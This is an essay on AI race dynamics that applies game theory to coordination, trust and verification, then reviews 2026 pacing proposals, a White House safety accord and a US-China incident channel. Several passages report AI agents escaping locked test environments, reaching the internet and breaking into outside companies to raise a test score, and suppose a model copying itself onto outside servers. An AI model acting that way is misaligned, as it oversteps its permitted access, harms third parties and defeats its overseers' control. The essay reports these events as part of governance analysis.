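# Using AI to improve coordination and trust, and what that could do for AI governance

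## Coordination failures, trust, and the argument for AI tools

The few companies that develop the most capable AI models, known as frontier AI companies, compete with one another, as do the states that host them. Each fears that a rival will overtake it if it slows down or spends more on safety, a pressure known as race dynamics. Several company leaders have nevertheless endorsed pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without halting development, but nobody wants to do it alone.

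Some researchers in AI governance, the study of the rules, institutions and agreements that steer AI, think that AI could help with this difficulty. The tools they have in mind would produce forecasts that rivals can share, check compliance without exposing secrets, mediate negotiations, and show people which sources are trustworthy. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025), written for the research organization Forethought, is an early general statement of the idea. Whether such tools could work depends first on why the parties fail to cooperate.

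A coordination failure is an outcome that is worse for everyone than another they could have reached by acting together. Economists sometimes reserve the term for cases where the better outcome would sustain itself once reached, but the broader sense also includes cases where it would not. A tool that helps in one case may be useless in the other, so we need to distinguish between the prisoner's dilemma, the assurance game and failed bargaining.

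### Slow or race

Suppose two developers, A and B, must each either slow down or race, and neither sees the other's choice before making its own. The numbers are how much A values each outcome, counting profit, safety and everything else it cares about. B values the outcomes the same way, with the roles reversed.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 4 | 0 |
| A races | 5 (or 3) | 2 |

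The outcome depends on the payoff for racing alone. If that payoff is 5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. If B slows, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by slowing. The same reasoning applies to B, so both race and each gets 2 instead of 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes that this argument requires each player to know only its own payoffs.

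For that reason, better information about B does not give A a reason to slow. If A thinks B will slow with probability p, racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, and slowing is worth 4p. The advantage of racing is 2 − p, which never falls below 1. Even if a forecaster could prove to A that B was certain to slow, A would get 5 by racing and only 4 by slowing.

If the payoff for racing alone is instead 3, perhaps because a reckless developer would share in any disaster it caused, the result is an assurance game: each party prefers restraint if, and only if, it is confident enough that the other will show restraint too. Philosophers also call this the stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. A does better by slowing if B slows (4 against 3) and by racing if B races (2 against 0). Racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, and slowing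 is still worth 4p, so slowing is better once p exceeds two-thirds.

Developers with these payoffs can still end up racing. If A thinks B is equally likely to race or slow, its average payoff is 2.5 from racing and 2 from slowing. Game theorists call racing "risk-dominant" here because it is the better bet when a developer doesn't know what the other will do, even though both would prefer that both slow. Evidence that raises A's estimate of p from 0.5 to 0.8 makes slowing the better choice without changing the payoffs. Evidence can also lower the estimate, so information helps them avoid a race only if both are actually disposed to slow.

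A prisoner's dilemma calls for a change in the payoffs. If an outside authority imposes a fine of 1.5 on any developer that races, a developer gets 3.5 from racing alone and 0.5 if both race. This turns the dilemma into an assurance game, in which a developer does better to slow if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to slow. A fine above 2 makes slowing the best choice whatever the other does.

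Repetition can have some of the same effect. If A and B expect to face the choice repeatedly, each can slow for as long as the other does and race forever after the first breach. A developer that races while the other slows gains 1 once and then loses 2 in every later round, so the threat is enough to deter racing whenever the chance of a further round is at least one in three. But each side has to be able to see what the other did. Verification, meaning checking that a party is doing what it agreed to do, can therefore help even when a developer would gain by racing alone, provided the parties will meet again and losing a single round is not fatal.

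### Which game are developers in?

Researchers disagree about this. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on a possible race between the United States and China to build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities), argues that the race would be an assurance game, which it calls a trust dilemma. In its view, racing would create such a high risk of war, loss of control over the AI and domestic upheaval that each state would rather abstain if it believed the other would. In the paper's illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both abstain and 1 if both race. If the other two payoffs are assigned as the paper's definition of a trust dilemma requires, a state gets 2 for racing alone and 0 for abstaining alone. With these payoffs, a state should abstain if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will.

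In a less encouraging example from the same paper, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America does not. It regards the two outcomes as equally bad, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would too. Both examples have the structure of an assurance game, but the confidence needed to cooperate ranges from slight to near certain, so we can infer little from that structure alone about whether countries will cooperate.

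*The Manhattan Trap* also distinguishes verification from commitment. Verification lets each side see whether the other has defected, without changing the payoffs. A commitment device changes the payoffs so that a party does best by cooperating, whatever the other does. The paper argues that commitment between states is unlikely to work, because no realistic penalty outweighs a threat to a state's survival. If that is right, and the game is a true prisoner's dilemma after all, AI tools could do little to help states cooperate.

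*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximizing firms that continually choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capabilities outrun safety, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end all their profits. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern of choices that neither firm could gain by abandoning on its own. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and at high risk only pacing is. In terms of the example above, loosely, a growing shared danger lowers the payoff for racing alone from 5 to 3 and eventually makes racing a poor choice even against a rival that races.

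This result qualifies the claim that information cannot fix a prisoner's dilemma. The claim holds for information about the rival, but information about the danger might show a developer that it had mistaken a payoff of 3 for a 5, and that its payoffs were never those of a prisoner's dilemma.

### Failed bargaining

Parties can also fail to reach a deal that both would want to keep. Suppose B has developed a safety technique that it would license for anything above $40 million, and A would pay up to $60 million. Any price in between would leave both better off, but neither knows the other's limit. B holds out for $58 million, A offers $42 million, each suspects the other of bluffing, and the talks collapse. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also attribute missed deals to too little time, too many parties, and facts that the parties cannot share openly.

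Some of this loss is unavoidable. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own price limit, and it is uncertain whether a worthwhile trade exists, no voluntary procedure can secure every beneficial deal without an outside subsidy. A commenter on *defense favoured coordination design sketches*, a post about AI tools for negotiation, calls this theorem the central example of the problem. The commenter suggests that reputation and repeated dealings could reduce the loss, but admits to having no theorem for that.

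### Common knowledge

In an assurance game, A needs confidence in B, and B's behavior depends on B's confidence in A, so it matters what each knows about the other's knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference between common knowledge and something everyone happens to know with a class whose instructor is running late. Every student may have heard this privately, and each may think she is the only one who has. Once a student announces it, the class has learned nothing new about the instructor, but everyone now knows that the others know.

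Suppose two developers, A and B, both have the payoff of 3 and would slow down together. Each has learned this about the other from a private source, but neither knows that the other has found out. A then has to consider that B may still think A is the tempted kind, with a payoff of 5, and will race in self-defense. A may therefore race despite knowing that B would prefer not to. A believable public statement could prevent this, but two private briefings could not.

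The problem gets worse with more parties. The encyclopedia describes a model by the political scientist Michael Chwe in which four people will each join a revolt if at least three take part. If they are arranged in a ring, each person knows only that they and their two neighbors are willing. Everyone therefore knows that three people are willing, but nobody joins because nobody can tell whether their neighbors know this too. If three of the four are instead linked in a triangle, those three revolt.

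A well-known puzzle by Ariel Rubinstein shows how strict the requirement can be. Two people try to arrange a meeting by e-mail, and every message triggers an automatic confirmation that has a small chance of getting lost. Rubinstein proved that perfectly rational players should make the safe choice however many confirmations arrive, just as if no one had written. He remarked that this is counterintuitive. Harvey Lederman has since traced the result to the assumption that everyone's perfect rationality is common knowledge. Without that assumption, a few messages can be enough for people to coordinate.

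Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed a weaker standard than common knowledge, called common p-belief: everyone thinks the fact is at least p likely, everyone thinks it at least p likely that everyone thinks so, and so on. This can support coordination if p is high enough. A developer that needs to be only two-thirds sure still needs to know that its rival has seen the same evidence. This is why there is interest in a shared forecast, a probability estimate that rival parties each accept and know the others accept.

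### Trust and trustworthiness

Discussions of confidence between rivals easily turn to building trust, which is different from trustworthiness. Trust is an attitude of the person who relies on someone else, while trustworthiness is a quality of the person relied on. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who discussed trust in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, and in later talks, argues that more trust is the wrong aim. The investors who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, for example, trusted him too much. O'Neill wants well-placed trust, which means trusting the trustworthy and distrusting the rest.

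In her view, that takes judgment about a particular person and a particular task. One can sensibly trust a teacher to teach children to read but not to drive the school bus. The judgment rests on whether the person is competent, honest and reliable at that task. O'Neill adds that people cannot create trust in themselves, because it is for others to give, but they can be trustworthy and provide usable evidence of it.

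In the slow-or-race example with the payoff of 3, A gets 0 instead of 2 if it trusts a B that then races. If it distrusts a B that would have slowed, A gets 3 instead of 4, and B, slowing alone, gets 0. A loses twice as much from misplaced trust as from misplaced distrust, so it needs odds of at least two to one that B will slow. That is the two-thirds threshold. A tool that made A more confident about everyone would leave it exposed to partners who race. A useful tool has to raise A's confidence in partners who will keep their word and lower it in those who will not. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes one family of tools in similar terms, as ways to make it easy to know what is trustworthy and to reward honesty.

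### The argument in five premises

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt start from existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, and look for AI applications that would lower it. They distinguish epistemic tools, which help people form accurate beliefs, from coordination tools, which help parties reach, check or enforce an agreement. (They also discuss tools for specific dangers, such as automated safety research and monitoring for new pathogens, which raise other issues.) As it bears on coordination, their argument comes to this:

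1. Some coordination failures come from poor shared information, promises that nobody can verify, or bargaining that costs too much.
2. AI can reduce these obstacles cheaply.
3. The parties would use the tools.
4. The gains would exceed the harm from misuse.
5. Deliberate effort can bring the tools forward in time.

They conclude that many more people should work on such applications, and suggest around 30 percent of those in the existential-risk field. If any of premises 1 to 3 is false, the tools would do nothing about race dynamics. If premise 4 is false, they would do harm. If only premise 5 is false, the tools may still be excellent, but there is no reason to speed up their development.

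Premise 1 requires real cases in which the parties would hold back if they knew enough or could communicate easily enough. This must be true of every party whose restraint the others depend on. If B has the payoff of 5 and A has the payoff of 3, B will race. A can work that out, so A races too, even though A did not want to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a common knowledge prisoner's dilemma, and here accurate information about B makes A more certain to race.

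Premise 2 depends heavily on the word "cheaply", because human forecasters, inspectors and mediators already exist. AI would have to be enough faster, less expensive or more discreet to make possible agreements that are now out of reach. AI forecasts would need a good record on questions like those that divide the parties, many of which have no precedent. An AI inspector would have to catch cheating without leaking anything else. An AI mediator would have to find deals that the parties miss, within the limits that Myerson and Satterthwaite established.

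The parties also have to use these tools, in most cases jointly. A forecast that only A consults may inform A's opinion, but it does not give A and B common knowledge. Both would have to accept the same tool, or at least each other's, and keep accepting it when they disliked the answer. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt point to some practical conditions, including a trusted brand, institutions ready to adopt the tool, and privacy protection good enough for cautious users. A commenter on *defense favoured coordination design sketches* adds that if every negotiation tool runs on the same class of models, the tools will all share any blind spot or favoritism those models have. A developer might well hesitate to let a competitor's model mediate.

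Premise 4 is a comparison, and its truth depends on who gets the tools and in what order. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that better coordination could help small cliques take power and keep it. They worry most about tools for making binding commitments, because parties might race to extort one another with credible threats, or humanity might lock in choices before it is wise enough to make them. The post on coordination sketches adds price-fixing, crime rings and coup plots to the risks. The secrecy that would let two rivals safely compare sensitive plans would help conspirators just as much. The premise therefore holds only if the tools are designed to favor open and lawful uses, or if their benefits are large enough to outweigh the harm from other uses.

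Premise 5 is about timing. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) concedes that commercial investment may outweigh any early push. If it does, the push must either pay off during a critical period or have lasting effects. The push must also not speed up AI in general so much that it cancels out the time gained.

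## Where AI governance fails to coordinate

The case for using AI to improve coordination assumes that some parties would hold back if they knew more about one another, could check one another's promises or could bargain more easily. That assumption had an unusually public test between July and November 2026, when staff and chief executives of the leading AI companies, the US president and the Chinese government all endorsed some form of joint caution about AI. They agreed on much less than they endorsed, and the obstacles varied.

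### Racing between companies

Three disclosures helped build momentum for a safety slowdown, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In April, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. In June, it disclosed that its Claude models were writing more than 80 percent of its internal code, and called for a globally coordinated way to pause. On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused its model training in response.

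The same month, 1,171 employees of frontier companies, including the most senior scientists at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI, signed a public statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). By September, its web page listed 1,386 names. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research, on the grounds that every company and country is under strong pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they promised nothing on behalf of their employers. However, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the text.

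John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the statement because it helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination. A public list of names does this well because each company's staff can see who signed and know that their rivals can see it too. The list made it common knowledge that many insiders want the option of slowing down, but it did not show whether OpenAI would slow down if Anthropic did.

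Axios called the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma, and it may be one, but the signatories' complaint also fits an assurance game. Slowing alone is a bad move in both. The games differ in whether a company would slow down if it were sure that its rivals were slowing, and the statement doesn't cover that.

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and argued for slowing down now. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed by the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of agents had attacked targets unrelated to its task. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions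 of dollars of damage.

Amodei proposed that frontier companies give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its rivals did. Under his plan, companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. By that night the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with him, according to the technology commentator Michael Parekh in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (2026). Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had dissented two days earlier. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the evaluators a "great idea" and said his company would admit them too (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026).

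Apart from the evaluators, these endorsements committed the companies to very little. None of those reported specified a rate, a starting date or a penalty. The endorsements also concealed a bargaining problem. Limiting the rate of progress tends to preserve the companies' ranking, which suits the leader, arguably Anthropic at the time. A company in fourth place might want joint restraint but reject a limit that kept it there. Nvidia sells chips to most of the competing companies, so it gains from a race whoever wins.

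Companies may be in a game where each would slow down if the others did, or in one where each would race regardless. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the level of shared danger determines which game they are in. One can read Amodei's essay as an argument that the danger is now high enough to make a joint slowdown stable. Rivals who accept that argument still need acceptable terms and assurance that others will slow down too, while those who don't accept it will race even if they are certain that Anthropic is slowing down.

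### Antitrust law

Competitors who agree to slow down also risk breaking the law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts generally treat an agreement among rivals simply to limit output as illegal, without asking whether it did any harm, and they could view a pact to train fewer or weaker models the same way. Good intentions are a poor defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that bidding would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected this defense, holding that the Sherman Act does not permit the argument that competition is itself unreasonable.

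Amodei acknowledged that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Others think the industry exaggerates the legal problem. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before working on safety. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao, 2026) dismisses the request for an exemption as "a ruse".

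The critics are right about much of the agenda, because a company can slow its own work, let in evaluators or publish an account of an accident without agreeing on anything with a competitor. Courts also tend to judge joint safety standards case by case, weighing their benefits against their effect on competition. The legal risk is greatest for an explicit agreement between companies to limit how fast they develop AI, which is the part of the agenda that no company can carry out alone.

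Antitrust law makes it harder for rivals to bargain and makes some of their agreements unenforceable. AI cannot fix this, though a neutral inspector, human or machine, could at least spare rivals from showing each other their plans, which antitrust authorities also object to. Only a government can make an illegal agreement legal. Congress could pass an exemption, and the Defense Production Act of 1950 already gives companies a defense against antitrust claims when they act under a voluntary agreement that the federal government has approved. The government used that provision during the pandemic in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate.

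### Promises that nobody can check

On September 29 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the president's new name for AI in general.) Alessandro Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should set up:

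- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they find
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the company's board that oversees all this and receives the reports

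The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards. The text leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law but creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

None of the four layers concerns speed, so a company could satisfy all of them while training its next model faster than the last. The accord also does little to help rivals trust each other, because each company's auditors report to a committee of its own board. Google learns nothing from a clean audit of OpenAI unless OpenAI publishes it, and a company with a bad audit has a strong incentive not to publish it.

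On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (described in Zachary Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). However sincere OpenAI's leaders are now, a rival that reads this has little reason to rely on their word and needs better evidence.

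Verification tools are best suited to this failure. If a company would slow down once it was confident in the others, evidence that they are keeping their promises could be enough. In *...Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) doubts that it is. Amodei compares outside evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can punish the bank. His objection is decisive if the companies are in a one-time prisoner's dilemma, but weaker if they are in an assurance game or if rivals can respond to a breach by speeding up again.

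Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) credited the accord with advocating steps similar to his evaluators. He also reported that Anthropic had begun working with its own evaluators, and asked for legislation.

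### Incidents and safety findings

The accord's internal controls are also meant to stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. Mascellino reports that by the time of the signing, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without authorization. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents. The three companies had run into much the same problem within months, which suggests that each could have learned from the others' first accident.

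Incentives discourage AI companies from sharing safety information. A company that reports an accident faces embarrassment, attention from regulators and perhaps a lawsuit, while the benefit goes largely to rivals who learn what to fix. If each company would rather read the others' reports than publish its own, they face a prisoner's dilemma with many players, of the kind economists call a public goods problem. Safety research has a milder version of this problem, since the company that pays for a new technique gains nothing directly when a rival adopts it.

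Amodei believes that a force he calls a race to the top works in the other direction. He writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. By his account, those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. If he is right, being open about safety can be worthwhile for a company. However, his account is the only evidence given. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to cite whatever practice shows that they fit in, so rivals may get a false idea of what matters to recruits. He adds that a company that tries to lead by example also has to stay near the front of the AI race, which pushes the others to go faster.

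Commercial aviation has a different remedy. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system to which pilots and other aviation workers report mistakes and near misses. Its staff remove names before sharing the lessons, and the regulator usually waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation. AI could do some of what those staff do, such as removing trade secrets from an incident report or spotting the same fault in reports from several companies. This would reduce the drawbacks of sharing for a company but would not give it a reason to accept those that remain, which is why Amodei's proposed law would require companies to disclose serious incidents.

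### Racing between states

The United States and China made their own agreement a few days before the accord. On September 20, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Ana-Maria Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he kept American export controls on AI chips out of the discussion. China's commerce ministry then announced that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI as part of their trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

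When President Xi visited Washington on September 25, the White House announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day in nearly identical words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements side by side. The press compared the channel to the nuclear hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis.

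The governments left the practical details for later. On November 10 Bessent still described the channel as a plan. He said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later the November talks had not taken place, and neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that it was unclear how serious an incident had to be to trigger an alert.

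An incident channel is useful to both countries whichever game they are in. Neither wants to mistake the other's runaway software for an attack, and neither gives up any of its lead by using the channel. That probably explains why they could agree on it within a week, but it doesn't slow the race. ABC News reported that Amodei ranked possible agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A joint requirement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He thought the speed limit was conceivable because a country that goes from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little advantage. He compared it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side its deterrent.

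The confidence threshold from the slow-or-race example has a general form, which shows when a state would accept such a limit. Let G be what the state gains by slowing instead of racing if its rival slows, and L what it loses by slowing instead of racing if its rival races. If it thinks that the rival will slow with probability p, then slowing is better when

pG > (1 − p)L, or equivalently p > L / (G + L).

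This assumes that G is positive. If G is zero or negative and L is positive, the state will race however sure it is that its rival won't.

Both states have to pass the test, so cooperation becomes easier if both recognize a larger shared danger, which raises G, or if inspections give each of them good grounds for confidence, which raises p. Faster detection also helps because it reduces L. A state that discovers cheating within a week falls about a week behind, while one that takes a year to notice may never catch up.

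In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that making the risk from AI very small would take many years of slowdown. He says the American lead over China is far shorter than that, so an international deal is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China proves determined to race, he wants the United States to resume research as slowly as it can without losing.

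Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable because he thinks authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first. He would keep the export controls while talking to China. The controls protect the American lead, which reduces what the United States would lose if China cheated on a joint limit. But they may also convince Chinese leaders that such a limit would leave their country permanently in second place.

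### Emergencies without a joint plan

Companies and governments also have no agreed way to act together when something goes wrong. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026) argues that companies' safety policies concentrate on prevention, through tests of dangerous capabilities and conditions for release, and neglect the joint response if prevention fails. According to the paper, everyone invests too little in the capacity to respond because whoever builds it pays for it, while the benefits spread across the whole industry and the public. The paper suggests nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and critical infrastructure protection as models, since organizations in those fields make commitments in advance, share protocols and maintain a permanent forum for meeting.

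Suppose a company finds one of its models copying itself onto outside servers. It has to decide within hours whom to tell, how much of the model's workings to reveal and whether to shut down other systems. Its rivals have to decide whether to stop their own training runs while they look for the same behavior. If each waits to see what the others do, all may keep training for days. OpenAI paused its training after the Hugging Face incident, but the other companies had no common protocol for deciding whether to pause too or what evidence would justify starting again.

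Emergency planning is mostly an assurance problem, but a public goods problem comes first, because someone has to fund and rehearse the plan. During an emergency, each company would often be willing to stop if the others stopped, so a plan made in advance could need little outside enforcement. Emergency planning may also require the least sacrifice of any kind of coordination, since nobody has to give up a lead beforehand. AI tools could help by running exercises, drafting alert thresholds and translating technical reports for officials. Someone with authority still has to accept the thresholds, and the US-China channel was at that stage in mid-November.

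### Anthropic slows down alone

On November 30, Amodei published a second essay, which outlined legislation. The legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and create powers to control the pace of frontier AI development. The speed limit would be a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly better model to improve later ones.

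Anthropic also decided on its own to delay the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving capabilities. These were the first measures in the sequence to specify how much a company was willing to slow down.

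Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and six weeks without one large training run slows progress little if the researchers spend them finding improvements. The waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply again with each new model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Dewi Gould and J Bostock, 2026) uses the same project's model to estimate the effect on the arrival of superintelligence. Its estimates assume that the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress, and all of them are very uncertain.

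| Waiting period | AI research fully automated (Lifland) | Nearly all white-collar work automated (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months later | about 3.5–5 months later | 126 days later (for 60 days) |

Even the longer wait has a limited effect, since researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but a 60-day wait would add about a third of a year. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared Amodei's first proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the second essay, he changed the 50 to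 85. Lifland was less critical and thought the 14-day wait would be useful as practice.

Anthropic did this without waiting for anyone, which matters because a company that would slow only if it was sure its rivals would too would not have moved. But the step gives up so little that one would expect it equally from a company under heavy competitive pressure and from one that mainly wants to look responsible. Investors, at least, did not react badly. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news.

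### Profit, national advantage and honest disagreement

Many people who want a slower race think that a lack of assurance explains little of the racing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, blames the market. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf thinks Amodei's moral concerns cannot be aligned with his self-interest, and that an executive who was worried enough would have delayed the sale.

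Axios estimated in the summer that roughly 40 percent of the American stock market depended on expectations about AI. According to Basu, in its leaked prospectus Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors that its technology could pose existential risks. OpenAI's conduct fits the diagnosis less well. Altman postponed its public offering until the company could "make confident safety decisions", though it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

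Karpf's view is compatible with game theory, because profit is part of the payoffs. He disputes that the companies are in an assurance game. If he is right, taxes, liability or regulation might slow the companies down, but better information about one another will not.

The White House opposes a slowdown partly because it doesn't want the United States to lose its edge over China, as ABC News reported in September. Basu writes that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, and that he has vowed not to "stifle" a technology he expects to eclipse the Industrial Revolution. Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, whereas Xi said at their summit that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Trump also thinks companies can police themselves.

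Trump objects to falling behind, not to all interference with AI companies. In June, as Parekh recalls, the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. For a president who sees a large prize and little danger, G in the calculation above is negative, and proof that China was slowing down would only make the prize look easier to win. Verification would therefore not change his mind, but a forecast of the danger might if he believed it.

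People who take the danger seriously also disagree about how much slowing it calls for. Amodei thinks that the right choices can make the risks very small, Lifland wants years of slowdown, and Häggström would halt development. Inspectors could not settle this, because the dispute is about what the parties should promise. They disagree partly about facts, such as how long researchers need to learn to control AI systems much more capable than themselves. Forecasts that all sides trusted could narrow that disagreement. The rest of the dispute is about what delay is worth. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, counts the lives AI might save as a reason against each year of delay.

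A company can fairly easily show that it is racing only because it lacks assurance that its rivals would slow down too. It can publish how much and for how long it would slow down, which rivals would have to join, and what proof it would accept. This is stronger evidence than praising a competitor's essay, because a company that would race anyway risks having its offer accepted.

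## Does knowing more about rivals slow a race?

A company that offers to slow down if its rivals do must decide how much to tell them about its progress. Openness seems likely to help, since rivals who know where they stand have less to fear from one another, but a company that learns a rival is just behind it may also decide that being careful would put its lead at risk. The best-known formal model of an AI race suggests that the danger grows as developers know more about capabilities. That result depends heavily on how the model determines the winner, and it concerns only one of several kinds of information that rivals might share.

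### A race that the highest score wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, with every value between 0 and a maximum, μ, equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

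A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster caused by any team at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score, so capability mostly decides the race when the maximum capability, μ, is large, and recklessness mostly decides it when μ is small.

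All teams choose their safety levels once, at the same time. Armstrong and colleagues compare three settings:

- no information, in which no team knows any capability, even its own
- private information, in which each team knows only its own capability
- public information, in which every team knows every capability

A team may not know its own capability. In 2013, for example, AI researchers knew what staff and money they had but not how hard the problem was, so they could not tell how close they were to solving it.

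### Working out the risk for two teams

Suppose that capabilities are public and that A is ahead of B. If A chooses safety level s, B can win only by making up A's lead with weaker precautions, so B's safety level has to be below s − lead. Winning this way is worth almost s − lead to B. If B stays behind instead, A builds the AI, which is worth (1 − e)s to B. B therefore tries to overtake when

s − lead > (1 − e)s, or equivalently s > lead / e.

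A would lose the race if its safety level exceeded its lead divided by enmity (e), and it has no reason to go lower, because it is winning anyway. Its safety level therefore equals that ratio, capped at 1, as in the paper. B sets its safety level at (1 − e) times A's, just low enough that B would win if A became any more careful.

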